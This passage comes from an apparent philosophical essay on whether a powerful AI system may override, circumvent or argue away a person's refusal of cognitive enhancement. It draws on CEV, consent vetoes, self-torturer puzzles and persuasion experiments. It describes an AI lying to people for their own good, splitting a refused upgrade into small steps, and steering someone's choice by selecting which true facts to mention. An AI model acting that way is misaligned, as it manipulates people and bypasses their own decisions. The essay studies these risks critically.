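The veto as written is also too strict about accidents. If a clinic treats 10 million willing people and has a one-in-a-million chance each time of treating someone who refused, it can expect ten mistakes, so a system that had to avoid every mistake could never open the clinic. The veto could instead cover only changes that the system knows someone has refused, or would know if it checked, and leave accidents to ordinary safety standards. The original veto is also too lenient about people nobody has asked. It counts only expressed refusals, so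 the system could upgrade Ruth before telling her that the upgrade existed. To prevent this, the rule would have to require actual consent from everyone able to give it.

### Lies that are good for you

A recent proposal uses the same structure to protect honesty. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want AI systems to aim at competence, which includes solving the user's actual problem, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The system may not violate these constraints to get better results, and it can decline a task that it cannot do without violating one.

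Kazeev and Phan explain that honesty has to be a constraint because patients who are overconfident about a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so a system judged only by outcomes would learn to lie to people for their own good. A CEV system would tell any benevolent lies that idealized humanity approved of, but Kazeev and Phan's system would not, because they refuse to let "even extrapolated wanting override the constraints".

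Overriding a person's refusal resembles a benevolent lie, since both bypass her judgment for her benefit. But Kazeev and Phan don't include a right to refuse changes to one's body or mind among their constraints. English law now protects competent patients, but lawfulness would protect Ruth only as long as the law did. Kazeev and Phan use "the rule of law" mainly to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone, and a law requiring every adult to upgrade could meet that standard.

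Another part of their proposal may help Ruth more. They want AI to adapt to disagreements that no external benchmark can settle, such as the one between individualism and collectivism. The disagreement over whether to live within ordinary human limits looks similar. Serving Ruth competently would then include adapting to her side of it, though this would not give her a veto.

### What the companies have written

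Anthropic's January 2026 constitution gives its models a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. The models are not allowed to weigh these constraints against other considerations. The constraints have the structure of Nozick's side constraints, because they limit what the model itself does and don't require it to prevent such acts by others.

Respect for a user's decisions about her own life is a value that the model weighs with others, including her well-being, and is not one of the hard constraints. If she wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Anthropic wants the model to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favor autonomy. This is closer to the penalty rule with a large λ than to a veto.

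OpenAI protects people's choices partly by limiting the goals its models pursue. Its *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Such a model, like a Task AGI, has much less reason to override Ruth.

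The October revision keeps the chain of command and makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. According to Newsroom America, it also explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. OpenAI wants the models to remain faithful to human oversight while doing so.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new spec philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example might involve a user who firmly refuses something the model is confident she would later be glad to have.

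### Asking again, or asking a judge

Designers could also replace the veto with a delay, after which the system asks again. This suits Ruth's case, since she may give up her false belief about her memories when she has seen more evidence. But the procedure favors acceptance if every "no" is provisional and the first "yes" is final. Suppose a wavering person has an independent 10% chance of accepting each year. Over 20 years, the chance that she accepts at least once is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If she has to accept two years in a row, the chance falls to about 16%.

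A person who refuses an enhancement should also be able to tell the system to stop asking. If the system may go ahead after a certain number of refusals, her refusals only postpone the override.

The Last Judge acts on a much larger scale. Yudkowsky considers appointing someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the future that CEV would produce and answer only yes or no. The system could not go ahead until the judge said yes. Arbital suggests that if the answer is no, the programmers should learn nothing else. The judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

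This drastic arrangement is meant to keep programmers from looking at the result and overriding whatever they dislike. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks who looked might reject a good future because it lacked glorious deaths. If they refused on principle to look, an unforeseen flaw might turn their world into paperclips.

The judge's one-bit verdict, yes or no, can stop a catastrophe, but it can't convey Ruth's answer. Suppose the proposed future ends disease for 8 billion people and upgrades 80 million who refused. The judge can't approve ending disease and reject the upgrades. Giving each person a yes-or-no choice about one upgrade would take 8 billion bits. The judge also decides before the system starts, and so can't take account of someone who first refuses ten years later.

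Arbital describes another check, in which the people who contributed to the project get an up-or-down vote on everyone's CEV. This would help Ruth even less, because she might not be a contributor, and if she were, her extrapolated self would cast the vote, like the other contributors'.

Designers could still use both a Last Judge and a personal veto. The judge might catch a system that had gone badly wrong, while the veto would protect Ruth from one that worked as intended.

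### Where Ruth ends and her world begins

Giving Ruth a veto over changes to herself requires a boundary between her and everything else. Reading a novel changes her brain, and so does falling in love. Yudkowsky warns that if nobody could affect anyone else without consent, much of human nature would disappear, including parts he values. Some influences on her mind therefore have to be allowed even though she never agreed to them.

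Mathematical work on boundaries offers one way to draw the line. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world into a living system and its environment, E. The system has an interior, V, and a boundary made up of its perceptions, P, and its actions, A. If the boundary is perfect, the environment can affect the interior only through the system's perceptions. Critch calls any leak "infiltration" and measures it with conditional mutual information, which for one moment to the next is roughly:

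*infiltration = I(next V and A; E | present V, A and P)*

This is how much an observer who already knows the system's present interior, actions and perceptions could learn about its next interior state and actions by also looking at the environment. At a perfect boundary, it is zero.

Putting extra neurons in Ruth's brain while she sleeps adds infiltration, whereas explaining the upgrade to her doesn't, because the explanation reaches her through her eyes and ears. If she had agreed to the operation, it would cross her boundary without violating it. Critch illustrates this with Alex and Bailey, two single-celled organisms that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary if Bailey opens it by following its own decision rule. Ruth's relevant decision rule would be the one she has now, so the system wouldn't need to extrapolate anything.

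Critch suspects that different kinds of living systems could agree on respect for boundaries more easily than on most preferences, because boundaries rest on concepts that outside observers can check. He also recommends the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a model for how a powerful nonhuman institution should treat people.

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* collects related proposals and several difficulties. One proposal, by a researcher known as Davidad, is a safety plan that would keep AI from crossing boundaries. According to a summary, the plan could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary. Consent solves much of this problem, since a patient can ask for treatment.

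A commenter on the compilation raises a harder case, in which an AI automates the entire economy, waits until people have lost the ability to run civilization themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, although the AI never interferes with anyone's body or mind.

In a milder case, a system that may not upgrade Ruth could still redesign workplaces, transport and even street signs so that only enhanced people could use them. It would have a reason to do so, because her veto would no longer block the upgrade once she gave in. But if her veto also covered all her surroundings, she could forbid her neighbors' upgrades because they would change her street.

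It would be better to limit the veto to her own body and mind and to guarantee that refusing won't cut her off from ordinary work and services. The system should also be barred from making refusal harder in order to win her consent. Her friends could still upgrade and become people she no longer understands. She might reasonably regret that, but they have the same right to decide about their own minds.

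Some cases would still be difficult. If the system ended aging with a treatment released into the air, Ruth's brain would change along with everyone else's. The boundary test counts that as a change to her, even though nobody singled her out. To respect her veto, the system would have to offer the treatment to each person individually.

### The Americans of 1800

Yudkowsky's main worry about letting people check the future in advance is whether the past should have "a veto over the future". His comparison of 1800 with 2000 illustrates how moral progress can horrify people. If everyone alive in 1800 could have blocked whatever shocked them, slavery might have lasted much longer.

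Under a rule like Ruth's, someone in 1800 who disapproved of interracial marriage could have declined to enter one, but could not have vetoed other people's marriages. Ruth's refusal doesn't bind her future self either, because she can accept the upgrade next year. It may prevent an enhanced Ruth from ever existing, but someone who never exists isn't deprived of anything.

The worry is more serious when people refuse for others. Parents who turn down an enhancement for a child make a decision that the child has to live with. A veto over their own bodies and minds doesn't give parents the power to refuse for a child, so designers would need a separate rule for children.

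### One upgrade, two people

Personal rights can conflict with giving people what they all prefer. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970) and illustrated it with the choice of whether a prude, a less prudish man or neither should read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

Suppose the system has only one upgrade, which it can give to a refuser, to an enthusiast, or to nobody. The refuser wants nobody to have it, but would rather take it herself than see the enthusiast become more powerful. The enthusiast thinks it would do the refuser a lot of good. If she can't have it, he would rather take it himself than let it go to waste.

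| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | Nobody | Herself | The enthusiast |
| Enthusiast | The refuser | Himself | Nobody |

Three reasonable principles then produce a cycle:

1. The refuser decides whether she or nobody gets the upgrade, so "nobody" beats "the refuser".
2. The enthusiast decides whether he or nobody gets it, so "the enthusiast" beats "nobody".
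3. If both people prefer one outcome to another, it wins. Both would rather the refuser had the upgrade than the enthusiast, so "the refuser" beats "the enthusiast".

Every option open to the system violates one of the principles. The refuser's veto doesn't cause this by itself. Without the second principle, which gives the enthusiast an equal right to accept the upgrade, "nobody" would rank first, "the refuser" second and "the enthusiast" third. Adding that principle creates the cycle, but it would be hard to defend Ruth's right to refuse while denying the enthusiast's right to accept.

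Nozick replied to Sen that rights remove some options and let people choose among the rest, rather than ranking outcomes. The veto rule likewise removes the option of upgrading the refuser, and if the enthusiast has a right to accept, he gets the upgrade. Both would have preferred the refuser to have it, so respecting their rights leads to an outcome that both consider worse.

They could still reach that outcome by agreeing that she will take the upgrade in return for his giving it up, since she would then no longer be refusing. But the system must not impose this deal on the grounds that their idealized selves would agree to it, because that would again be hypothetical consent.

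Sen's result also depends on counting preferences about other people's minds. Cederborg's rule would ignore the refuser's wish to keep the enthusiast unenhanced unless she was concerned for his well-being or he approved of counting it. Without that wish, the two no longer agree that she should have the upgrade instead of him, so the cycle disappears.

### Who has to approve the veto?

A veto that applied only while people's idealized selves endorsed it wouldn't be a veto. Ruth's idealized self wants the upgrade and might stop endorsing the veto to get it, so the protection could fail in the kind of case it was meant for.

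But if idealized selves have no say, the designers are imposing the rule on humanity. Yudkowsky objects to writing rights into CEV for this reason, arguing that predetermining the outcome "makes it a farce". He still lets its builders set some limits. They may switch the system off before the final decision to set it irrevocably in motion, but they may not steer it while it runs. He also writes that he would decline to help people get certain things even if their extrapolated volitions coherently wanted them, and he thinks CEV could properly decline too.

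A veto over changes to one's own mind resembles that kind of refusal to help. It restricts what the machine may do to Ruth without choosing anyone else's future. The comparison isn't exact, because a permanent veto would affect the future more than a decision not to build the machine. But the veto avoids much of Yudkowsky's worry about rules that later generations can't remove, because Ruth can give up her protection at any time by accepting the upgrade, and so can anyone else able to decide.

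Kazeev and Phan suggest a way to justify constraints without appealing to what idealized selves would want. They argue that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules are necessary for achieving almost any set of goals. A similar argument could support the veto, since a person can't reliably pursue her goals if a machine is allowed to replace those goals whenever it predicts that she would approve.

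This argument is a stronger reason to respect Ruth's desires than to respect her refusal of a modest memory aid, because the aid would probably help her achieve most of her goals. To justify respecting that refusal too, the designers would have to accept that the decision is hers even when it makes her less able to get what she wants.

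## Can a series of small consents lead to an enhancement the person refuses?

A veto blocks the upgrade that Ruth refused, but the system could divide it into ten smaller upgrades and offer them one at a time. If she accepts them all, she ends up with the mind she turned down, even though the system never acted against her stated decision. She might accept because each small upgrade looks worth having by her unchanged values, or because each one alters the values she uses to judge the next.

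### Ten thousand dollars a week

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so the money always looks worth taking. But at the highest settings he is in so much pain that he would gladly give back his whole fortune to return to 0.

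The man likes money and dislikes pain as much at the end as at the start. His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

Ruth could face a similar series. Suppose each of ten upgrades gives her a memory improvement she values at 5 points, but makes conversation with her unenhanced friends feel a little slower. The first upgrade lowers her enjoyment by 1 point, the second by another 2, and so on up to 10 for the last. She doesn't notice a loss of 10 points or less.

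| Upgrades taken | Total gain | Total loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 6 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 9 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 55 | −5 |

Ruth would refuse all ten as a package, because they would leave her worse off than she is now. When they come one at a time, she notices only the gains and accepts every one. By the end she misses her friendships as they were and wants her old mind back.

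### Which upgrade was the mistake?

Philosophers disagree about whether the self-torturer makes a mistake at any particular setting. In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Arntzenius and McCarthy think he could find the point where the money stops being worth the pain. He would try the settings in different orders and describe how each one feels. If he calls one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time, the second probably hurts a little more. A system could keep similar records of how Ruth's conversations feel to her.

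In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) reply that such records wouldn't help a smoker if every cigarette carried the same small, independent risk of cancer. The tradeoff would never change, so there would be no turning point. If each upgrade had a 5% chance of ruining Ruth's friendships, she might accept one upgrade but refuse all ten, which together carry about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

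Their own solution begins with what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary to finish a book, but someone who always finds something better to do will never finish it. Her behavior over the whole period is irrational even if none of her individual choices was. Having the project also makes it permissible for her to put down the newspaper and write, although reading one more article would do the book no harm.

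Living within ordinary human limits is also a vague project, since no single small upgrade ends it. On this account, Ruth can rationally refuse an upgrade that looks worth having on its own. A system that checks her refusals for mistakes therefore couldn't dismiss this one as irrational just because she can't name a loss that outweighs the gain.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the simpler view that some step is a mistake, but we can't tell which. He compares the puzzle to a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains must. In his model, each setting adds 5 points for money and increases the pain by about a third, so the man should stop at setting 10. If the man's preferences are too vague to identify the best setting, he should stop somewhere in the region where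 it might lie.

Ruth's table follows the same pattern, and her sixth upgrade leaves her worse off whether or not she notices. But Elson concedes that refusing the money would be hard to justify if neighboring settings really felt identical, since pain is bad only because of how it feels.

Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point at the start and sticking to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that a man who went all the way to setting 1,000 without ever making a plan has still gone wrong, even though he has broken no plan. White thinks the man's mistake was to compare each setting only with the one just before it, when he should have asked whether planning to go that far would have been reasonable at the outset.

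White borrows the philosopher Erik Carlson's rule of stopping at the highest setting that one prefers to every lower setting. Ruth would stop after four or five upgrades, since she is indifferent between the two. If she can't tell neighboring states apart, she can compare more distant ones. By trying zero, five and ten upgrades, she would find that five are better than none and that ten are worse than five.

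### The pill that changes Gandhi

Ruth can make these comparisons because she judges every option by the same values. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a case where the values change. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, and he refuses. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone.

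The original Gandhi might be willing to take five of these pills and no more. But after five pills he has only 95% of his original reluctance to kill, and going down to 90% doesn't seem so bad to him. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with losing another 5%, he eventually goes on a killing spree.

Values can also drift far in a direction that sounds admirable. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, applies the idea to CEV with himself as the subject. He starts out wanting to be more altruistic. Later versions of him extend their concern to all sentient creatures and then further, until the seventh Armstrong values objects and dislikes seeing them destroyed.

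Let 0 stand for Ruth's present desires and 100 for the desires she would have if enhanced. She accepts any change of up to 10 points from her current state and refuses any larger one.

| Where Ruth is now | Farthest point she accepts | Would she accept 100? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No |
| 10 | 20 | No |
| 50 | 60 | No |
| 90 | 100 | Yes |

Ten upgrades of 10 points each take her to 100. If she had kept judging from 0, she would have refused the second one.

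The self-torturer wants to go back and can't, but Ruth at 100 doesn't want to, because her old desires are now 100 points from her current ones. An undo button would therefore protect her from upgrades that spoiled her friendships, but not from ones that changed what she wants. She would return only if someone offered her the way back 10 points at a time. She accepts small changes in either direction, so whoever chooses the offers decides where she ends up.

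### Did Ruth consent to the result?

She agreed to every upgrade and could have stopped at any point. People ordinarily change in much the same way. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift toward those of their new country. We don't usually say that someone who emigrated twenty years ago never consented to her present life. One commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* imagines children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and who look for a safe solution to the "problem of growing up".

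Small steps can also be a sensible way to make a large decision. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, the researcher Shahar Hechtlinger suggests small steps for choices that people can't reverse. Ruth would learn things from one modest upgrade that she couldn't learn from any description, and she might reasonably want another.

Ruth's approval at the end is weaker evidence of consent. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, like his friends who were parents. He had a child, became boring and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" But the man at least knew what he was likely to become and chose parenthood anyway,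 whereas Ruth considered the enhanced mind and refused it.

A person can also agree to each part of a change without agreeing to the whole. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets the earlier settings and doesn't expect any later ones. He seems rational each time he takes the money, even though he ends up in agony. Ruth would be in his position if the system presented every upgrade as a single offer, because she would have agreed to ten separate upgrades but not to the series.

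Also, nobody directs ordinary growth toward a chosen result. An emigrant's neighbors don't plan each conversation to shift her values by an amount she will tolerate. If Ruth asks for one upgrade, likes it and later asks for another, her path resembles the emigrant's, and the result is plausibly her own doing. But if the system chose the size and order of the ten upgrades to bring her to a state she had refused, they were all parts of a single plan, and her refusal should have blocked it before the first upgrade.

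### Warnings and pauses

Even a system with no such plan may foresee where its offers will lead, and if it does, it should tell Ruth. But a warning may not be enough. Quinn's self-torturer already knows where the dial leads, and he can even try any of the settings at the start of each week, yet the next $10,000 still looks worth taking.

A warning may also alarm Ruth less as her values change. At 80, being told that she is heading for 100 warns her of a change of only 20 points. At 0, the warning would alarm her more, but she might not believe it, since she will be free to refuse every later upgrade. She may also be unable to imagine the endpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses experiences, such as falling in love, that change both what a person knows and what she prefers.

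Pauses between upgrades can fail as a safeguard. The self-torturer has a week between settings, and it doesn't help him. When values change, a pause can even make the next step easier, because it gives the person time to get used to what the system has done as well as time to reflect. Suppose Ruth's reference point moves half the remaining distance to her new state each year. Just after moving to 10, she still judges from 0 and would refuse to go beyond 10. A year later she judges from 5 and accepts anything up to 15, and after several years she accepts almost 20.

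### Agreeing to the whole path, or to part of it

The system could ask Ruth to accept or refuse the whole path before it begins. She would refuse to go to 100, and so would lose the small upgrades she wanted. Alexander finds it odd to say that Gandhi should turn down the first pill, which is "basically a free million dollars". A commenter on Armstrong's essay considers a similar rule, under which an AI makes no change if the person would now object to where the later changes lead. The commenter points out that a profoundly racist person would then never accept non-racist values.

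Ruth could keep the early gains by setting a limit in advance. Alexander recommends a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary point that becomes a dividing line because people commit to defending it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Ruth could tell the system never to take her past 10, whatever she says later.

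Choosing the limit may be difficult. Another commenter imagines asking an AI to prevent sequences like Armstrong's. The AI asks which step it should forbid first. The user admits he isn't smart enough to say and asks for a little more intelligence. The AI then asks him which upgrade methods are safe.

A limit also has to hold when the person reaches it and may want to move it. The self-torturer can still see the point of his plan when he reaches his stopping place, because he dislikes pain as much as ever. Gandhi's values have changed by the time he reaches 95%, so he would rather move his limit to 90%. If Ruth at 10 may move her limit to 20, it won't protect her from drifting, but if the system holds her to the original limit, it denies a competent adult something she wants because of what she used to want. That is less serious than changing her mind against her will, and she set the limit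 herself, but she might have set it in ignorance.

If the upgrades are reversible, Ruth could arrange at the start that the system must temporarily restore her to 0 before she can move the limit. She would then decide with her original desires and whatever she had learned since. But the upgraded Ruth would have to agree to be restored. At 10 she probably would, because her old desires are still within the 10 points she accepts, but if she had set the limit at 50, she would refuse.

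## May a superintelligence argue a person out of refusing?

A system that may not upgrade Ruth against her will, all at once or in ten steps, can still try to change her mind. Arguing seems to respect her in a way that operating on her does not, because she can weigh the system's reasons and still say no. Argument also passes Critch's boundary test.

But a system has a strong incentive to argue with a person who has vetoed its plan. Suppose it values the upgrade at 150 points and predicts that a conversation would raise the chance of Ruth agreeing from 5% to 45%. The conversation is then worth 60 points (150 × 0.4) to the system, whether it teaches her something or wears her down.

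### Choosing what to say

A friend who argues with Ruth has to guess what might persuade her. A system that can predict what her idealized self would want can probably also predict how the actual Ruth would react to each thing it might tell her. Suppose her willingness to accept stands at 40 out of 100, she accepts at 50 or more, and these six statements are all true:

| Statement | Effect on her willingness |
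|---|---|
| Enhanced people keep their old memories | +10 |
| Most enhanced people are glad they did it | +8 |
| Many of them find more beauty in music and physics | +6 |
| Many drift away from their unenhanced friends | −9 |
| Most want different things within a year | −8 |
| Nobody has ever reversed the upgrade | −7 |

Ruth ends up back at 40 and declines if she hears all six, but reaches 64 and accepts if she hears only the first three. The system never lies to her, but it determines her answer by choosing what to mention. Mitchell similarly argues that advertisers and political campaigns may mislead audiences by choosing which arguments each audience sees, even when they use only rational persuasion.

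Every speaker leaves things out. A surgeon doesn't recite a textbook, but she mentions the scar because it matters to the patient's decision, and she would do so even if she expected it to put the patient off. We could ask whether the system would likewise still tell Ruth a given fact if it predicted that the fact would make her refuse.

### What the experiments found

Present AI systems are very good at changing opinions in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters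 who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers. Debaters coached with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them reached only 9.7 points. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

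Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

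The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people who answered again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of a similar effect remained after one month. For Ruth, this is a reason to put a long delay between the argument and the operation. If the system operated the day after a conversation persuaded her, she might later stop being persuaded but still have the upgrade.

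Covert persuasion was much weaker in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

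Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an open debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. These conclusions are reassuring about elections, but less so about Ruth if she relies on the system every day and it can raise the subject at any time.

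Neither experiment tested a decision very close to hers. The participants judged policies or gave away part of a small bonus, and nobody asked them to alter their own minds permanently. The debaters had picked policies they expected to argue for well, so views on those policies may have been easier to change than a conviction someone has held for decades. No AI had a detailed model of the person it was talking to. These systems also persuaded people by saying a great deal, while a superintelligence might need only three well-chosen sentences.

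### Can giving reasons be disrespectful?

Even an honest argument may fail to respect the listener. In "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014), the philosopher George Tsai argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of her ability to recognize or weigh them herself. Such reasons can be insulting and intrusive. *Paternalistic persuasion* summarizes two further conditions in his account: the speaker conveys that the listener can't reason well enough, and gets in the way of her reasoning independently.

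Telling Ruth that her memories would survive doesn't obviously meet these conditions, because she only lacks a fact, as anyone might. Arguing against her attachment to ordinary human limits comes closer, because the system does it on the grounds that a more intelligent Ruth would supposedly decide better. She has already thought about how she wants to live, and the system is in effect telling her to reconsider.

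*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be objectionable, but for a different reason, namely that it can be contrary to the person's will. On this view, an argument Ruth once welcomed may wrong her after she has asked the system to stop, even if the system's opinion of her intelligence hasn't changed.

Choosing not to argue with someone can also be disrespectful. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) describes a professor on his way to lecture on vaccine misinformation who meets a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. He has the evidence with him but says nothing, because he decides that she couldn't weigh it properly. Galley thinks this treats her as a thing to be managed, and that we have at least a provisional moral duty not to give up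 on persuading people for reasons like his.

If a system knew that Ruth's memories would survive and didn't tell her because she was "not ready", it would make David's mistake. Galley's duty rules out silence for that reason, but not silence out of respect for her wish to be left alone, so it doesn't require the system to keep arguing with her.

Galley also describes a persuader who expects the listener to appreciate the reasons but leaves her no room to argue back. This is a serious problem when a superintelligence argues with a person. Ruth may be free to reply, but if the system has an answer to everything she could say, her replies can't change much. To treat her as a partner in the argument, the system would have to let her objections count against its forecast that the idealized Ruth would accept, for instance by lowering its confidence in that forecast.

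People may not try to argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. But the evidence is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were persuaded to a similar degree whether they thought they were talking to a person or an AI.

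Yudkowsky's answer in 2004 was that a CEV arguing with people would harm them. That is a good reason to oppose a campaign against Ruth's way of life, but it seems too strong an objection to one sentence about her memories. His answer is also hard to reconcile with his own measure of distance, because how readily a person agrees with an extrapolated wish depends on who explains it. If a superintelligence could persuade Ruth in ten minutes, the upgrade might look close to what she already wants only because the system is very good at explaining.

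### Insight or mind-hacking?

We need a way to tell an argument that helps Ruth see something from one that only changes her. Carlsmith asks how to separate legitimate persuasion from "mind-hacking." One test he considers is whether a method would have worked whatever its content, which would count against it. A fiery orator who could convince you of anything fails this test, as does a pattern of pixels that could do the same.

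An experiment on conspiracy theories shows how such a test might work. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. When they told it to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting the theories.

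A system could run the same kind of check on its model of Ruth. It would try to talk her into the upgrade, then start again and try to talk her into refusing it for life. If both attempts succeeded, her agreement would mostly reflect the system's skill. A rule against false statements should make it much harder to argue her belief about her memories in one direction than in the other. But the rule wouldn't help much with her attachment to ordinary limits, since the system can build a case for either side from true statements, as it could with the six in the table.

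Carlsmith himself finds the test too narrow, because some messages might reprogram people through their content. For example, a description of enhanced music might be so captivating that everyone who hears it wants the upgrade. It would pass the test because it couldn't make people want anything else. The test may also rule out too much. People grow attached to whatever town they come from and would have loved a different one just as well, but we don't usually call that brainwashing.

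His example of a machine that induces bliss is harder still. People who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive a very strong reward signal of the same kind that travel or love produces. They may have discovered something or become addicted. If the system offered Ruth a free week of enhancement to let her judge for herself, she would face the same uncertainty about whatever she felt at the end.

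We can at least check whether a conversation brought a person's factual beliefs closer to the truth. Full-information accounts allow no such check on how Ruth should live, so whether the conversation was enlightening may depend on whether we judge it by her desires before it or after it.

### Serving desires that the system has changed

This problem already arises in ordinary AI systems, which can affect the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models the problem formally and finds that common training methods may reward an AI for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. The alternatives it examines either still risk such influence or make the AI too cautious.

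Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment* and argue that AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences. Even asking a question can influence them. They cite the finding that people favor a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die. So a system that asked Ruth about the upgrade without arguing would still have to choose between saying "99% of people keep every memory" and "1% lose some".

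Their account divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Ruth's false belief affects only a practical goal. Her attachment to ordinary limits belongs to identity or values, so arguing her out of it would change her much more than correcting the belief would. The argument could still be legitimate, because people do sometimes revise their values for good reasons, but the system should need a stronger justification for starting it than for correcting the belief.

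Kanwal and Tran want alignment to govern how AI influences people's preferences over time, so that the changes are, among other things, reflectively endorsed and free of manipulation. Ruth might welcome the limits on manipulation. But she objects to having her desires remade, and an AI system supervising how they develop could easily become another way of remaking them. "Reflectively endorsed" also leaves open whether she has to endorse a change before it happens or only afterward.

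### Four rules for talking to Ruth

Designers can't remove all influence, but they can limit how the system argues. Four possible rules would affect Ruth's reasons differently:

| Rule | False belief about her memories | Attachment to ordinary limits | Objection to having her desires remade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only when asked | May last, because she sees no need to ask | She hears no argument she didn't invite | She hears no argument she didn't invite |
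| Present the best case on both sides | Has no good case behind it | She hears her own view at its strongest | She learns how much upgrades really change people |
| Disclose the prediction | She may distrust a true correction | She knows what the system wants her to conclude | She learns that the predicted "yes" comes from a changed mind |
| Honor a request to stop | Lasts if she stops the system too early | The system leaves it alone | The system leaves it alone |

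**Answering only when asked** works well for Ruth's values but badly for her mistake, because she thinks she already knows what would happen to her memories and so has no reason to ask. An exception could let the system correct a factual error once, when she gives that error as a reason for refusing. The exception would need to be narrow, because "you are mistaken about the good life" can also be presented as a factual correction.

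**Present the best case on both sides.** The system would have to defend an ordinary human life as well as its best advocate could. Ruth would then hear all six statements in the table, but the system would still choose their order and emphasis. The rule shouldn't apply to settled facts, since inventing a respectable case for her false belief would mislead her.

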